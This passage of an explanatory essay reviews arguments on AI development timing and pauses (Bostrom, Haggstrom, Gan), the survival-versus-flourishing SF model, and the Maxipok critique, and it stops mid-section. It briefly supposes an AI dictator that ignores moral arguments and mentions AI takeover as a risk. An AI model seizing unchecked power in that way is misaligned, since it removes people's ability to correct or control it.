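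A date fixed in advance also can't reflect what researchers learn along the way. In another version of the model, the starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk. A single test at the start would lower the estimated risk from 50% to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad. Bostrom notes that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

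Pauses can also go wrong. A pause that comes too early may make people less willing to pause later, and one that exempts national security could shift development from civilian companies to the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance dangerously fast afterwards. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, because competition limits how long the pause can last, though competition may also mean that no developer has a lead to use.

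### Objections to counting only living people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. He also thinks the analysis confuses people's welfare with their preferences. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for living to 1,000. Many also want humanity to continue after they die.

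In the paper, Bostrom argues that the effects of concern for others could roughly cancel out, because older people might favour delay for the sake of their grandchildren while younger people might favour speed for the sake of their grandparents. This argument covers only concern for people who are already alive. Someone who wants there to be people in 500 years has another reason to wait, which concern for living grandparents does not offset.

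Even moderate concern for future generations can change the decision. Suppose a launch carries a 20% risk that falls by 6% a year, or 1.2 percentage points in the first year. On the person-affecting model, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than 1.9 points, so the launch should happen now. On the impersonal model with a 0.1% background risk, the threshold is only 0.08 points. A person who gives the two views equal weight would use the average threshold of 1.0 points and should wait, because the risk falls by more than that.

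Haggstrom also criticises the paper for never mentioning consent. He thinks anyone planning to launch superintelligence should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A calculation of average life expectancy cannot settle whether consent is needed, because people can have a right to refuse a gamble even if it raises the average.

Another objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that p can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. On the simplest model, it would then be better to kill 97% of people if this gave the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom has answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to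 advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. This explains why one might reject the killing, but it gives no positive reason to accept the gamble.

The models also treat immediate death as the worst possible outcome, but a superintelligence, or a ruler who controls one, might keep people alive in terrible conditions. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the break-even risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%.

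Bostrom says that he is examining one moral perspective and that his results do not by themselves support any policy. He has also said that the person-affecting view might be part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth working out. Haggstrom calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, meaning that the paper encourages a bold conclusion while Bostrom can retreat to a modest one. Haggstrom fears that policymakers will read the paper as a reason to hurry. The modest claim is sound, since we have to work out how delay would harm people alive today before we can weigh that harm against other concerns. But phrases such as "risky surgery" suggest a verdict on what humanity should do, which the models don't establish.

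### When nobody knows how fast safety improves

All these calculations require an estimate of how much safer each year of work will make the step. Gan studies what a regulator can promise without such an estimate, using the scenario in which 18 months of AI development at full speed carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. The regulator wants to cap the danger in any month at the equivalent of a hazard of about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also wants to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up.

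The two promises may conflict. Without any safety research, the hazard from just operating the final AI system would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. In the scenario's main case, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work would take at least about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the main case assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

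Gan finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of that level. Companies stop improving their AI for a year and use all their computing power for safety research, then follow the original development path a year late. By then their total computing power has quadrupled, so the same development work takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety. At the minimum productivity, the policy lowers the risk from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

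When the regulator has weaker evidence about how productive safety research is, it has to demand precautions that lose customers more value. If it could rule out productivity below the main case, a policy with 7.5 months of initial safety work would be enough to keep both promises, and customers would lose less, only 4.1% of five-year value. Learning how well safety research works would therefore be valuable even if it didn't improve the research.

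In the scenario's main case, the best time to pause is at the beginning. A 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety lowers the risk to 15% if it starts immediately. This conflicts with the advice to develop quickly and pause at the end. In Bostrom's basic models, AI causes a catastrophe only at launch, so a finished system is safe to study before then. Gan assumes that AI is already dangerous during development and becomes more so as it improves. A late pause then keeps the world at a dangerous stage, and what researchers learn during it comes too late to make the earlier stages safer.

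Pausing later can still be better if safety research is much more useful late in development. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best pause begins after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The gain is small even though these assumptions favour a later pause. The case for a late pause would be stronger if developers could reliably contain a finished system.

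Slowing development can also be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, one policy that limits the computing power available for improving AI raises the risk by 5.4 points by adding state risk. All these figures come from a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe.

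### How long a delay to ask for

Recent proposals to slow AI differ greatly in how long the delay would be. According to Gan, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that slowing AI progress could allow a year or two for safety work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan in July that would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

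Under the waiting rule, with a risk of 20% today, a two-year delay is better than going ahead now if it lowers the risk below 19.8% on the impersonal view, or below 18.4% on the person-affecting view with 1% mortality. A ten-year delay has to lower the risk below 19.2% on the impersonal view, a reduction of 0.8 points, or below 11.6% on the person-affecting view, a reduction of 8.4 points. These thresholds leave out the danger that a less careful rival takes the lead, which could be the largest disadvantage of a long delay.

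Some people directly state how much existential risk they would accept to avoid delay. One published figure is 0.1 percentage points to avoid a year's delay, close to the 0.08 in the first example. But this figure is for a situation where a government is already taking strong precautions, and most of it reflects the chance that an outside shock would disrupt those precautions during a longer wait. Leaving such shocks aside, the person who gave the figure would accept only about 0.002 points. At that rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered a 20% risk only to 19.99%.

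## Is it better to make survival likelier or to make the surviving future better?

A government deciding whether to delay a dangerous technology is choosing how much risk to take. A charitable foundation rarely has that control. The dangers exist whatever it does, and it can spend its money either on making a catastrophe less likely or on making the future better if none happens.

MacAskill and Trammell compare these two aims in *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), the source of the formula S × F. They call it the SF model, where S stands for "Surviving" and F for "Flourishing". Research on keeping advanced AI under control raises S, as does stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. Work on F includes deciding which values to give AI systems, who should own resources in space, and what rights AI systems should have if they turn out to have experiences.

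### Where survival ends and flourishing begins

MacAskill and Trammell count futures worth less than 0.001 as catastrophes. An AI takeover would probably not leave a future worth exactly zero, so if only such futures counted, most work against takeover would count as work on F. Under their threshold, a takeover that leads to a future worth 0.0005 lowers S, while one that leads to a future worth 0.01 lowers F. In a footnote to the reprinted *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026), they admit that this division can be unintuitive but say they couldn't find a better one.

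They expect the case for F would get stronger if people today could also change the chance of surviving later centuries, because making those centuries safer is more like improving the future than like preventing a disaster soon.

### The lower factor is the better one to raise

Raising S by one percentage point increases the expected value, S × F, by 0.01 × F, while raising F by one point increases it by 0.01 × S. A one-point increase therefore does more good when it goes to the lower factor.

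MacAskill and Trammell use S = 80% and F = 10% as an example, which gives an expected value of 0.080. Raising S to 81% would increase this to 0.081, while raising F to 11% would increase it to 0.088, a gain eight times as large.

They prefer to compare equal shares of what is missing. S is 20 points short of its maximum and F is 90 points short. Closing 1% of each gap raises S by 0.2 points, which adds 0.0002, or F by 0.9 points, which adds 0.0072. The improvement in F is now worth 36 times as much. In general the ratio is

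S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S)).

Closing both gaps completely gives the same ratio. Eliminating all risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future ideal would add 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

The table gives the two ratios for this example, for three other pairs of values that MacAskill and Trammell consider, and for a more dangerous world with a better future.

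| S | F | One point of F compared with one point of S | 1% of the gap in F compared with 1% of the gap in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher end of their range, from 1.9 to 9,801, and settle on a ratio of about 100. (The gains they list for the last pair are 100 times too large for a 1% change, but the ratio is correct.)

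Survival has the greater scale whenever S is below F, as in the first row. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has said that AI is about 90% likely to wipe out life on Earth this century unless there is a global moratorium. His estimate would put S at 10% or less, so flourishing would not have greater scale even if F were 10%.

### What counts as an equal effort?

For the same values of S and F, the ratio is 8 when comparing equal point increases and 36 when comparing equal shares of the gap. If we instead compare equal percentage increases in S and F, the two are worth the same.

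| Improvement | Gain from improving S | Gain from improving F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.01 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| Add one percentage point | 0.0010 | 0.0080 | 8 |
| Close 1% of the gap | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |

A foundation can't determine from the formula alone which row describes the projects it could fund. It needs to compare the percentage increases in S and F that the same money would buy. A project that raises S from 80% to 81% increases the expected value by 1.25%. To match it, an equally expensive project on F has to raise F only from 10% to 10.125%. Although that is just an eighth of a percentage point, the foundation would still have to find a project that could achieve it.

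The size of the gap in F also depends on how good the best feasible future is. Suppose a donor concludes that it is ten times better than she had thought, while her expectations about what will actually happen stay the same. F falls from 10% to 1%, and the ratio for equal shares of the gap rises from 36 to 396. But no project has become more effective. Closing 1% of the gap now requires almost doubling F instead of raising it by 9%. A large ratio is therefore a reason to look for ways to improve F, but it is not evidence that they exist.

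### Why F might be low

In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare reaching a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The sailors are more likely to reach the island if it is large, or if they are aiming for it and can navigate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the island is small, because a future can be wonderful in most ways and still lose most of its potential value through one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds.

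In one of their models, the value of the future is the product of many factors, each between 0 and 1. If people get each of ten factors 80% right, the product is 0.8^10, or about 11%. So a society that does well on every factor could still have an F close to 10%.

F is much higher if value saturates. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), MacAskill described a future in which a very large population lives extremely well, without war, for the five billion years until the Sun dies, but never leaves the solar system. Civilisation could in principle reach about 10^22 stars. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, this society achieves less than one part in 10^22 of the value possible. MacAskill said this conflicts with his common-sense intuitions.

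If a society like that is worth 90% of the best feasible future, and survival would usually lead to one, then F is about 90%. With S at 80%, closing 1% of the gap in S is worth 2.25 times as much as closing 1% of the gap in F. The case for prioritizing flourishing therefore depends heavily on whether enormous futures are far better than large ones. MacAskill finds it hard to accept that a 10% chance of a society 20 times as big and a 90% chance of extinction would be better than the happy society for certain. But he thinks views on which extra value diminishes have serious problems, and he does not claim to have a satisfactory answer.

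A future with a low F could still be good. Fin Moorhouse pointed out in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) that a future could be far better than today's world and still be worth only a tiny fraction of the best one.

Alien civilisations might lower F further. MacAskill and Trammell measure value by the difference life from Earth makes, and they think there is about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. Suppose aliens would in expectation use half of the resources we would have used, and use them equally well. If the two civilisations meet, they split what both could reach, so a quarter of what humanity uses would have gone to the aliens anyway. Subtracting the value the aliens would have created lowers F from 10% to 7.7%.

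### Which worlds need saving?

The world saved by preventing a catastrophe may not be a typical one. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) considers two theories of human psychology. Under one, violence keeps declining until people live in permanent peace, while under the other, anger and impulsiveness lead to new wars and mass torture forever. Deflecting an asteroid saves an average future because asteroids are as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, but preventing a nuclear war tends to save a worse future because such wars are more likely in a violent world.

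MacAskill and Trammell later gave an example with numbers. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10%, and the total risk is 20%. Of that risk, 19 points come from the possibility that the world is badly run and only one point from the possibility that it is well run. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the probability that the world is badly run is therefore 19/20, or 95%. The expected F of the world they saved is

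0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

A point of S is then worth about a fifth of what an F of 10% suggests.

The effect is slightly larger than this. F is the expected value *given survival*, and a well-run world is more likely to survive, so F in the example is 12% instead of 10%. A donor who ignored the link between risk and quality would think closing 1% of the gap in F was worth 29 times as much as closing 1% of the gap in S. Accounting for the link raises the ratio to 185.

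But this applies only to dangers that are concentrated in badly run worlds. An asteroid defence, for example, might lower the risk by one point in both worlds. The futures it saved would be worth 10% on average, so each point of risk it removed would be worth about five times as much as one removed by a project that cut risk in proportion to the danger in each world. The selection effect is therefore most useful for choosing between ways of raising S.

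One reader of Trammell's essay objected that a nuclear war could start by accident, in which case preventing it would reveal little about how violent people are. Trammell agreed that this might leave little difference between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids. Another reader argued that behaviour depends on circumstances, so someone nearly starting a war today would be weak evidence about how people will behave in the distant future.

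The worlds that need saving could also be better than average. Nobody knows how much an AI system could achieve with a given amount of computing power if its algorithms were as efficient as possible. If it could achieve a great deal, AI could become dangerous very quickly, which makes a takeover more likely. But a civilisation that survived could also create more value with the same computers. A future saved by preventing an AI takeover would therefore probably be unusually promising. MacAskill and Trammell think this consideration is weaker than the one about badly run worlds, though they accept that this is debatable.

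### Neglectedness and tractability

Scale is one part of a framework that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, often use to compare problems. The other parts are tractability and neglectedness:

- scale is the good done by closing 1% of the gap;
- tractability is the share of the gap that a 1% increase in resources would close;
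- neglectedness is how large a percentage increase an extra dollar represents, which is greater when people spend little on the problem.

Multiplying the three gives the good done by an extra dollar. This is why MacAskill and Trammell compare equal shares of each gap. If closing 1% of the gap in F is harder than closing 1% of the gap in S, that is a difference in tractability.

They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel. That would leave flourishing's advantage in scale, which they put at about 100 times. Depending on where the two guesses fall within their ranges, an extra dollar for flourishing would do 10 to 1,000 times as much good as an extra dollar for survival. Yet they conclude only that flourishing is at least roughly comparable in priority to survival.

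The modest conclusion is more reasonable than the result of the multiplication. MacAskill and Trammell also consider it plausible that S is 65% and F is 50%. Flourishing then has an advantage in scale of only 1.9, and the same guesses imply that working on it does anywhere from a fifth to 19 times as much good as working on survival. MacAskill says tractability is the strongest argument against his view and the reason he isn't confident that flourishing should come first.

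The argument that flourishing is more neglected than survival starts from people's wish to stay alive. If a life is valued at $10 million, Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect the government to spend that much, but they expect spending to rise as the dangers become clearer. They see no similar demand for, say, making good use of resources outside the solar system.

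At the symposium, Christopher Clay objected that the government's value of a life doesn't reflect what the public wants, since spending per life saved is much higher in air travel than in disease prevention. Tremlett added that officials designed that value for much smaller trade-offs. If they are right, the trillion-dollar figure is weak evidence that large sums will go to survival. But the comparison depends only on people caring much more about survival than about distant galaxies, and they still might.

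The same difference in demand makes flourishing less tractable. Convincing people that a danger is real may be enough to get them to act against it, whereas work on flourishing may require them to care about something new. Some may even oppose it, since people who profit from AI systems, for example, would have a reason to deny those systems rights. A single country can stockpile protective equipment, but progress on space governance or digital minds usually requires regulation, often international. And if superintelligence arrives within a few years, this new field may not have time to achieve anything.

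MacAskill and Trammell reply that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times more tractable would be almost completely solved after one doubling, so few large, neglected problems can be that easy. For a problem ten times less tractable, solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Some problems are that hard, but MacAskill and Trammell think these usually have a recognisable feature, such as the lack of any plan for solving them.

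They are more impressed by the history of AI safety. A decade ago the field seemed intractable to them, with almost nowhere to donate or work. It now has dozens of organisations, partly because of early research and the training of new people. They suggest starting work on flourishing in a similar way, with small versions of later problems. For instance, rules about who may mine asteroids could set precedents for dividing up other star systems.

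The comparison shows that a field can grow from almost nothing, but a field can grow without solving its problem. Judging tractability requires knowing how much the field has lowered the risk of an AI takeover, which MacAskill and Trammell don't estimate.

### The Existential Choices debate

The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on the same choice from 17 to 23 March 2025, a few months before the series appeared. Users voted, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, on whether "it is better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction" than to improve the futures in which we survive. The vote was about where the next person or dollar should go.

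Many voters also left comments, which were displayed with their votes. About two thirds of these roughly 80 votes leaned towards disagreeing, which favours improving the surviving future. Many votes were close to the middle, and commenters may not be typical of all voters.

The vote is also hard to compare with the SF model, because "our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth. Many participants did not count it as extinction if an AI killed every human but carried on as an intelligent civilisation. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century. MacAskill, who counted any event after which intelligent life would never return, put it at 1% to 5%. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted strongly against the statement even though he thought AI risk deserved the most attention, because he regarded preventing a bad AI takeover as a way of improving the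 surviving future. In the SF model, preventing a takeover that leaves an almost worthless future raises S.

Supporters of work on survival mostly argued that it was more tractable. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), a commenter named Buck wrote that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett also appealed to moral uncertainty. He argued that futures he would have supported a century ago would probably seem bad to him today, whereas most moral views recommend preventing extinction.

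This is a good reason not to commit the future to one plan. MacAskill agrees and proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can thrive, and society makes its major decisions after careful reflection. People who disagree about the ideal future could support viatopia. It would raise both S and F, so it is a less useful example of choosing between them.

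Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, worried that improving the future can be a zero-sum contest. If utilitarians gain control of an extra 5% of the universe, everyone else loses that 5%. This objection does not apply to improvements that people with different values would all welcome.

On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that everyone has a reason to worry about extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another participant replied that almost every political movement tries to improve the future. Shiller answered that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are preparing for a world where highly capable AI is common.

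### Will the improvements last?

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a more basic difficulty at the symposium. Extinction is permanent, but later generations can undo improvements to values and institutions. In the SF model, only lasting changes matter much. If S is 80% and F is 10%, a reform that would raise F by one point needs at least a one in eight chance of lasting to do as much good as raising S by one point.

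Mogensen suggested that the case for flourishing might therefore depend on lock-in, an event that fixes the character of the future for a very long time. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Rulers could use advanced AI to enforce their institutions indefinitely, or the first settlers of other star systems might be able to defend them against latecomers. Smaller changes could also last if they influenced how a later lock-in turned out. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

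Lock-in makes an improvement last, but people also have to know in advance which changes would be improvements. The later essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* accepts much of MacAskill's argument that events this century could have permanent effects but finds no evidence that we can predict whether those effects will be good. A space treaty signed now might prevent a better one written later with the help of superintelligence. Immortal people might hold on to bad values forever, or they might learn from their mistakes.

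This objection is stronger against work on F than against work on S. A foundation that prevents a pandemic doesn't need to know what the survivors will do, as long as the future is worth having on average. The objection is also weaker against work that keeps options open, such as preventing a small group from seizing permanent power. Futures worse than extinction, which the same essay criticises the series for leaving out, would complicate work on both F and S.

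The essay also argues that MacAskill understates his own conclusion. If the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, F could be as low as 10^−20, which would make flourishing astronomically more important than survival even if flourishing were extremely hard to improve. With 200 factors at 80% each, F would be about 4 × 10^−20. But if F is 10^−20, closing 1% of the gap between F and 1 means multiplying the expected value of the future by 10^18. A project that raised one factor from 80% to 100% would increase the expected value by a quarter, however many other factors there were, and raising S from 80% to 100% would do as much good.

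### Aiming for the best or improving the default

In the 2026 thread with Moorhouse, a reader asked whether people should aim for the ideal future at all if they will probably miss it. The reader compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and suggested improving the ship instead of looking for one small island. Moorhouse agreed that the best way to reach a great future could be a bad plan overall, such as concentrating all power in one place and hoping that whoever holds it chooses well. He said the series recommends asking whether an action makes great futures more likely, but only as a rule of thumb for increasing expected value. He hopes the two approaches favor similar actions in practice, and both count against concentrating power.

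Another reader asked why people who think F is low don't support pausing AI development immediately. A pause would give them time to learn how to make AI systems good at moral reasoning before those systems start advising everyone. In the SF model, a pause that raised F from 10% to 10.1% would increase the expected value by 1%, enough to offset about ten years of background risk at 0.1% a year.

One reply was that an international pause in two years' time might do ten times as much good as one now, because more capable AI could help with the research. The reader answered that AI may improve more slowly at philosophy than at mathematics or programming, where answers are easier to check. By the time of the later pause, AI could be much better at persuading people than at working out what is right. He also thought that a pause now could make a second one easier, so nobody would have to choose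 between them.

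## Should reducing existential risk come before every other long-term aim?

Weighing survival against flourishing requires estimates that hardly anyone can make. Nick Bostrom has proposed a simpler rule called Maxipok. Under this rule, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He bases it on the same reasoning as his argument that safety matters more than speed. He presents Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so he doesn't claim that it always gives the right answer.

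Beckstead (2013) objected in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that this reasoning supports a broader aim. It shows that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but preventing a catastrophe is only one way to affect that potential. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop the objection in *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026). They agree that reducing existential risk is important, but argue that many other projects rival it and that following Maxipok can do harm.

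### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi compare an action x with a baseline b in which the decision-maker wastes the time or money available. They write P_b and P_x for the probabilities of avoiding an existential catastrophe (S in the SF model), and K_b and K_x for the expected values of the future if none happens (F). Splitting the change in expected value in two, as in the earlier example of a project that lowers S and raises F, gives

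(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first term is the action's *existential impact* and the second is its *trajectory impact*. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only the chance of catastrophe, and so only the first term.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the danger of this with an invented case called Strong World Government. Small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. Governments can eliminate this risk by forming a strong world government. But doing so would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

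Let the future be worth 1 if humanity survives without a world government. Then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1, K_b is 1 and K_x is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05), or −0.05. Forming the government lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Under Maxipok, the governments should still form it, because the chance of an OK outcome rises from 99% to 100%.

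| Permanent loss of value | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 1% | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5% | +0.01 | −0.005 | +0.005 |

The break-even loss is 1%, because a certain future worth 0.99 is as good as a 99% chance of a future worth 1. Accepting a 5% loss would make sense only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. Dangers that the government doesn't affect don't change this comparison, since they reduce the expected value of both options in the same proportion.

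### Dichotomy

Maxipok would still be safe to follow if cases like this were impossible, as they would be if what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy were true. Dichotomy is the claim that the difference our civilisation makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to either zero or one particular high value, and that no action can produce anything in between. A surviving future could not then be 5% worse than the best ones.

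Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if their value varies continuously.

To see why Dichotomy favours reducing risk, suppose that a catastrophe is worth 0 and every other future is worth between 0.99 and 1. Improving the surviving futures can add at most 0.01, while cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% adds about 0.1, ten times as much. But if the best available project could cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would add about 0.001, less than a project that raised surviving futures from 0.99 to 1. So Dichotomy justifies Maxipok only if people can change the chance of catastrophe by much more than good futures differ in value. MacAskill and Assadi grant assumptions to this effect and focus on whether Dichotomy is true.

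### Would surviving societies converge?

One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was nearly ideal. Bostrom has suggested that many such civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in only objects that come close enough. Similarly, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might end up achieving 90%.

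They doubt this because power could end up with a single immortal dictator, such as an AI or a human mind running on a computer. The dictator might discover what is morally best and not care. Even if moral knowledge did change people's motives, a dictator who liked his present aims could refuse to listen to moral arguments. A dictator with no rivals would also escape the competition that might otherwise force all societies into one form. People who understood that pressure could also cooperate to resist it.

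An argument from wealth is harder to dismiss. As people get richer, their desire for personal comforts levels off, but their desire to do good may not. Suppose someone's utility is ln(x) + y/1,000,000, where x is the number of dollars she spends on herself and y is the number she spends on moral aims. An extra dollar spent on herself adds 1/x, and an extra dollar spent on moral aims adds one millionth. She therefore spends her first million on herself and the rest on moral aims. With $2 million she gives away half, and with $1 billion she gives away 99.9%. Even people with weak moral motives might eventually devote nearly all their resources to doing good.

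But some non-moral aims also continue to matter at great wealth. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can. A person who wants to be the richest in the world will lose interest in more wealth once nobody else comes close, but if many people share this wish, they can compete for resources without limit. People with moral aims can also be wrong about morality, and MacAskill and Assadi imagine such people building endless temples to their favourite god.

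A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that people who want to do whatever is right should come to agree as they share information. Sharing information wouldn't settle a dispute between people whose goals are already fixed, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows. It could bring agreement among people who are unsure what is right, although the mathematical results behind this argument assume that everyone has the same prior beliefs.

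Agreement might not lead to a good future either. If everyone settled on the same mistaken view, the futures in which humanity survived would resemble one another and Dichotomy might hold, but they could all be far worse than they might have been. To justify putting survival first, someone would have to show that people today couldn't influence which view later generations settled on.

### Does value have an upper limit?

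Dichotomy could also hold if value has an upper limit, because near-ideal futures might then be easy to reach. In the earlier gamble for a single prize, safety was the better improvement because value levelled off. MacAskill's common-sense intuition about a happy society that never leaves the solar system supports such a limit. He and Assadi describe a similar society of a hundred billion people. By the same intuition, a 0.1% chance of even the best possible future, with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, would not be better than having this society for certain.

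In the simplest version of the view, the value of an outcome is f(W), where W is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives and f rises towards a limit. One such function is tanh, which levels off at 1. If W is 3, the value is 0.995, and making W ten times larger brings it almost exactly to 1. But if W is 0.3, the value is only 0.29. Dichotomy therefore requires most surviving civilisations to be large and happy enough to come close to the limit. The limit must also be high enough that humanity hasn't nearly reached it already, because otherwise little of value would depend on the long-term future.

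On this view, how much good an action does now depends on how much wellbeing there was in ancient societies or is in alien civilisations, although neither seems relevant to what people should do today. The limit also stops affecting our choices if the universe is large enough. If aliens already contribute 1 to W and our civilisation can add either 0.01 or 0.02, the smaller addition raises tanh(W) by 0.0042 and the larger one by 0.0083. Doubling our contribution nearly doubles its value, so futures can differ greatly in value despite the limit.

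Very bad futures are a more serious difficulty. If a hellish world became ten times as large, it would seem to be many times worse, even to someone who thinks that a wonderful world of ten times the size would be little better. Suppose the choice is between letting a hell develop and using a technology that will either make it ten times larger or bring civilisation to a painless end. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper puts this condition at below 10%, which appears to reverse the two probabilities.)

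If badness has no limit, futures can vary continuously from worthless to terrible, so making a bad future less bad can be as important as preventing extinction. Survival might even have negative expected value. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if the happy society of a hundred billion is already close to the upper limit, a chance of just over one in 10^22 that someone fills all 10^22 reachable star systems with suffering would outweigh everything good about survival. Someone who accepted this would have a reason to promote extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

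A reader objected that lives worse than death would be rare as long as people could choose to end them, except when somebody creates suffering to threaten altruists. But farmed animals have no such choice today, and a future ruler could deny it to digital minds. Someone could instead hold that badness has a limit too, which would prevent tiny probabilities of hell from dominating every decision. They would then have to accept that making a large enough hell ten times larger hardly makes it worse.

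### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could also hold without convergence or a limit on value. Suppose one use of matter and energy produces thousands of times more value than anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that made valorium would create an enormous amount of value, and nearly every other civilisation would create almost none by comparison.

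This view is called Extremity of the Best. It is true if, among the ways that future civilisations are likely to use resources, the very best are on average more than a thousand times as valuable as the rest, not counting uses that do harm.

The comparison has to be with *likely* uses of matter. Civilisations won't necessarily choose worthless arrangements just because almost every possible arrangement is worthless. General Motors reliably makes working cars, even though almost every possible arrangement of car parts fails to produce one.

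The evidence on how widely human experiences vary in intensity is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests wide variation, although a factor of two is far from a factor of a thousand. But research on perception has found that sensations of light, sound and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. Both patterns could hold at once. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

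MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a thought experiment in which you choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best experience possible, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days are about 1/1,200 of ten years, so the second option gives more total wellbeing only if the best possible experience is over 1,200 times better than the best you have had. Most people probably wouldn't confidently choose it, but they may be unable to imagine what they are turning down. There are evolutionary reasons for terrible pain to be easier to produce than great joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in minutes but can't gain as much in that time. Beings with a different evolutionary history might experience joy as intense as our worst pain.

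MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the view. Even if it is correct, it supports ordinary work on survival less than it first seems to. A peaceful civilisation that never made valorium would have lost almost all its potential value, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. People who followed Maxipok would then have to spend much of their effort on influencing what later generations value, which Maxipok seemed to rule out.

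### Dividing up the universe

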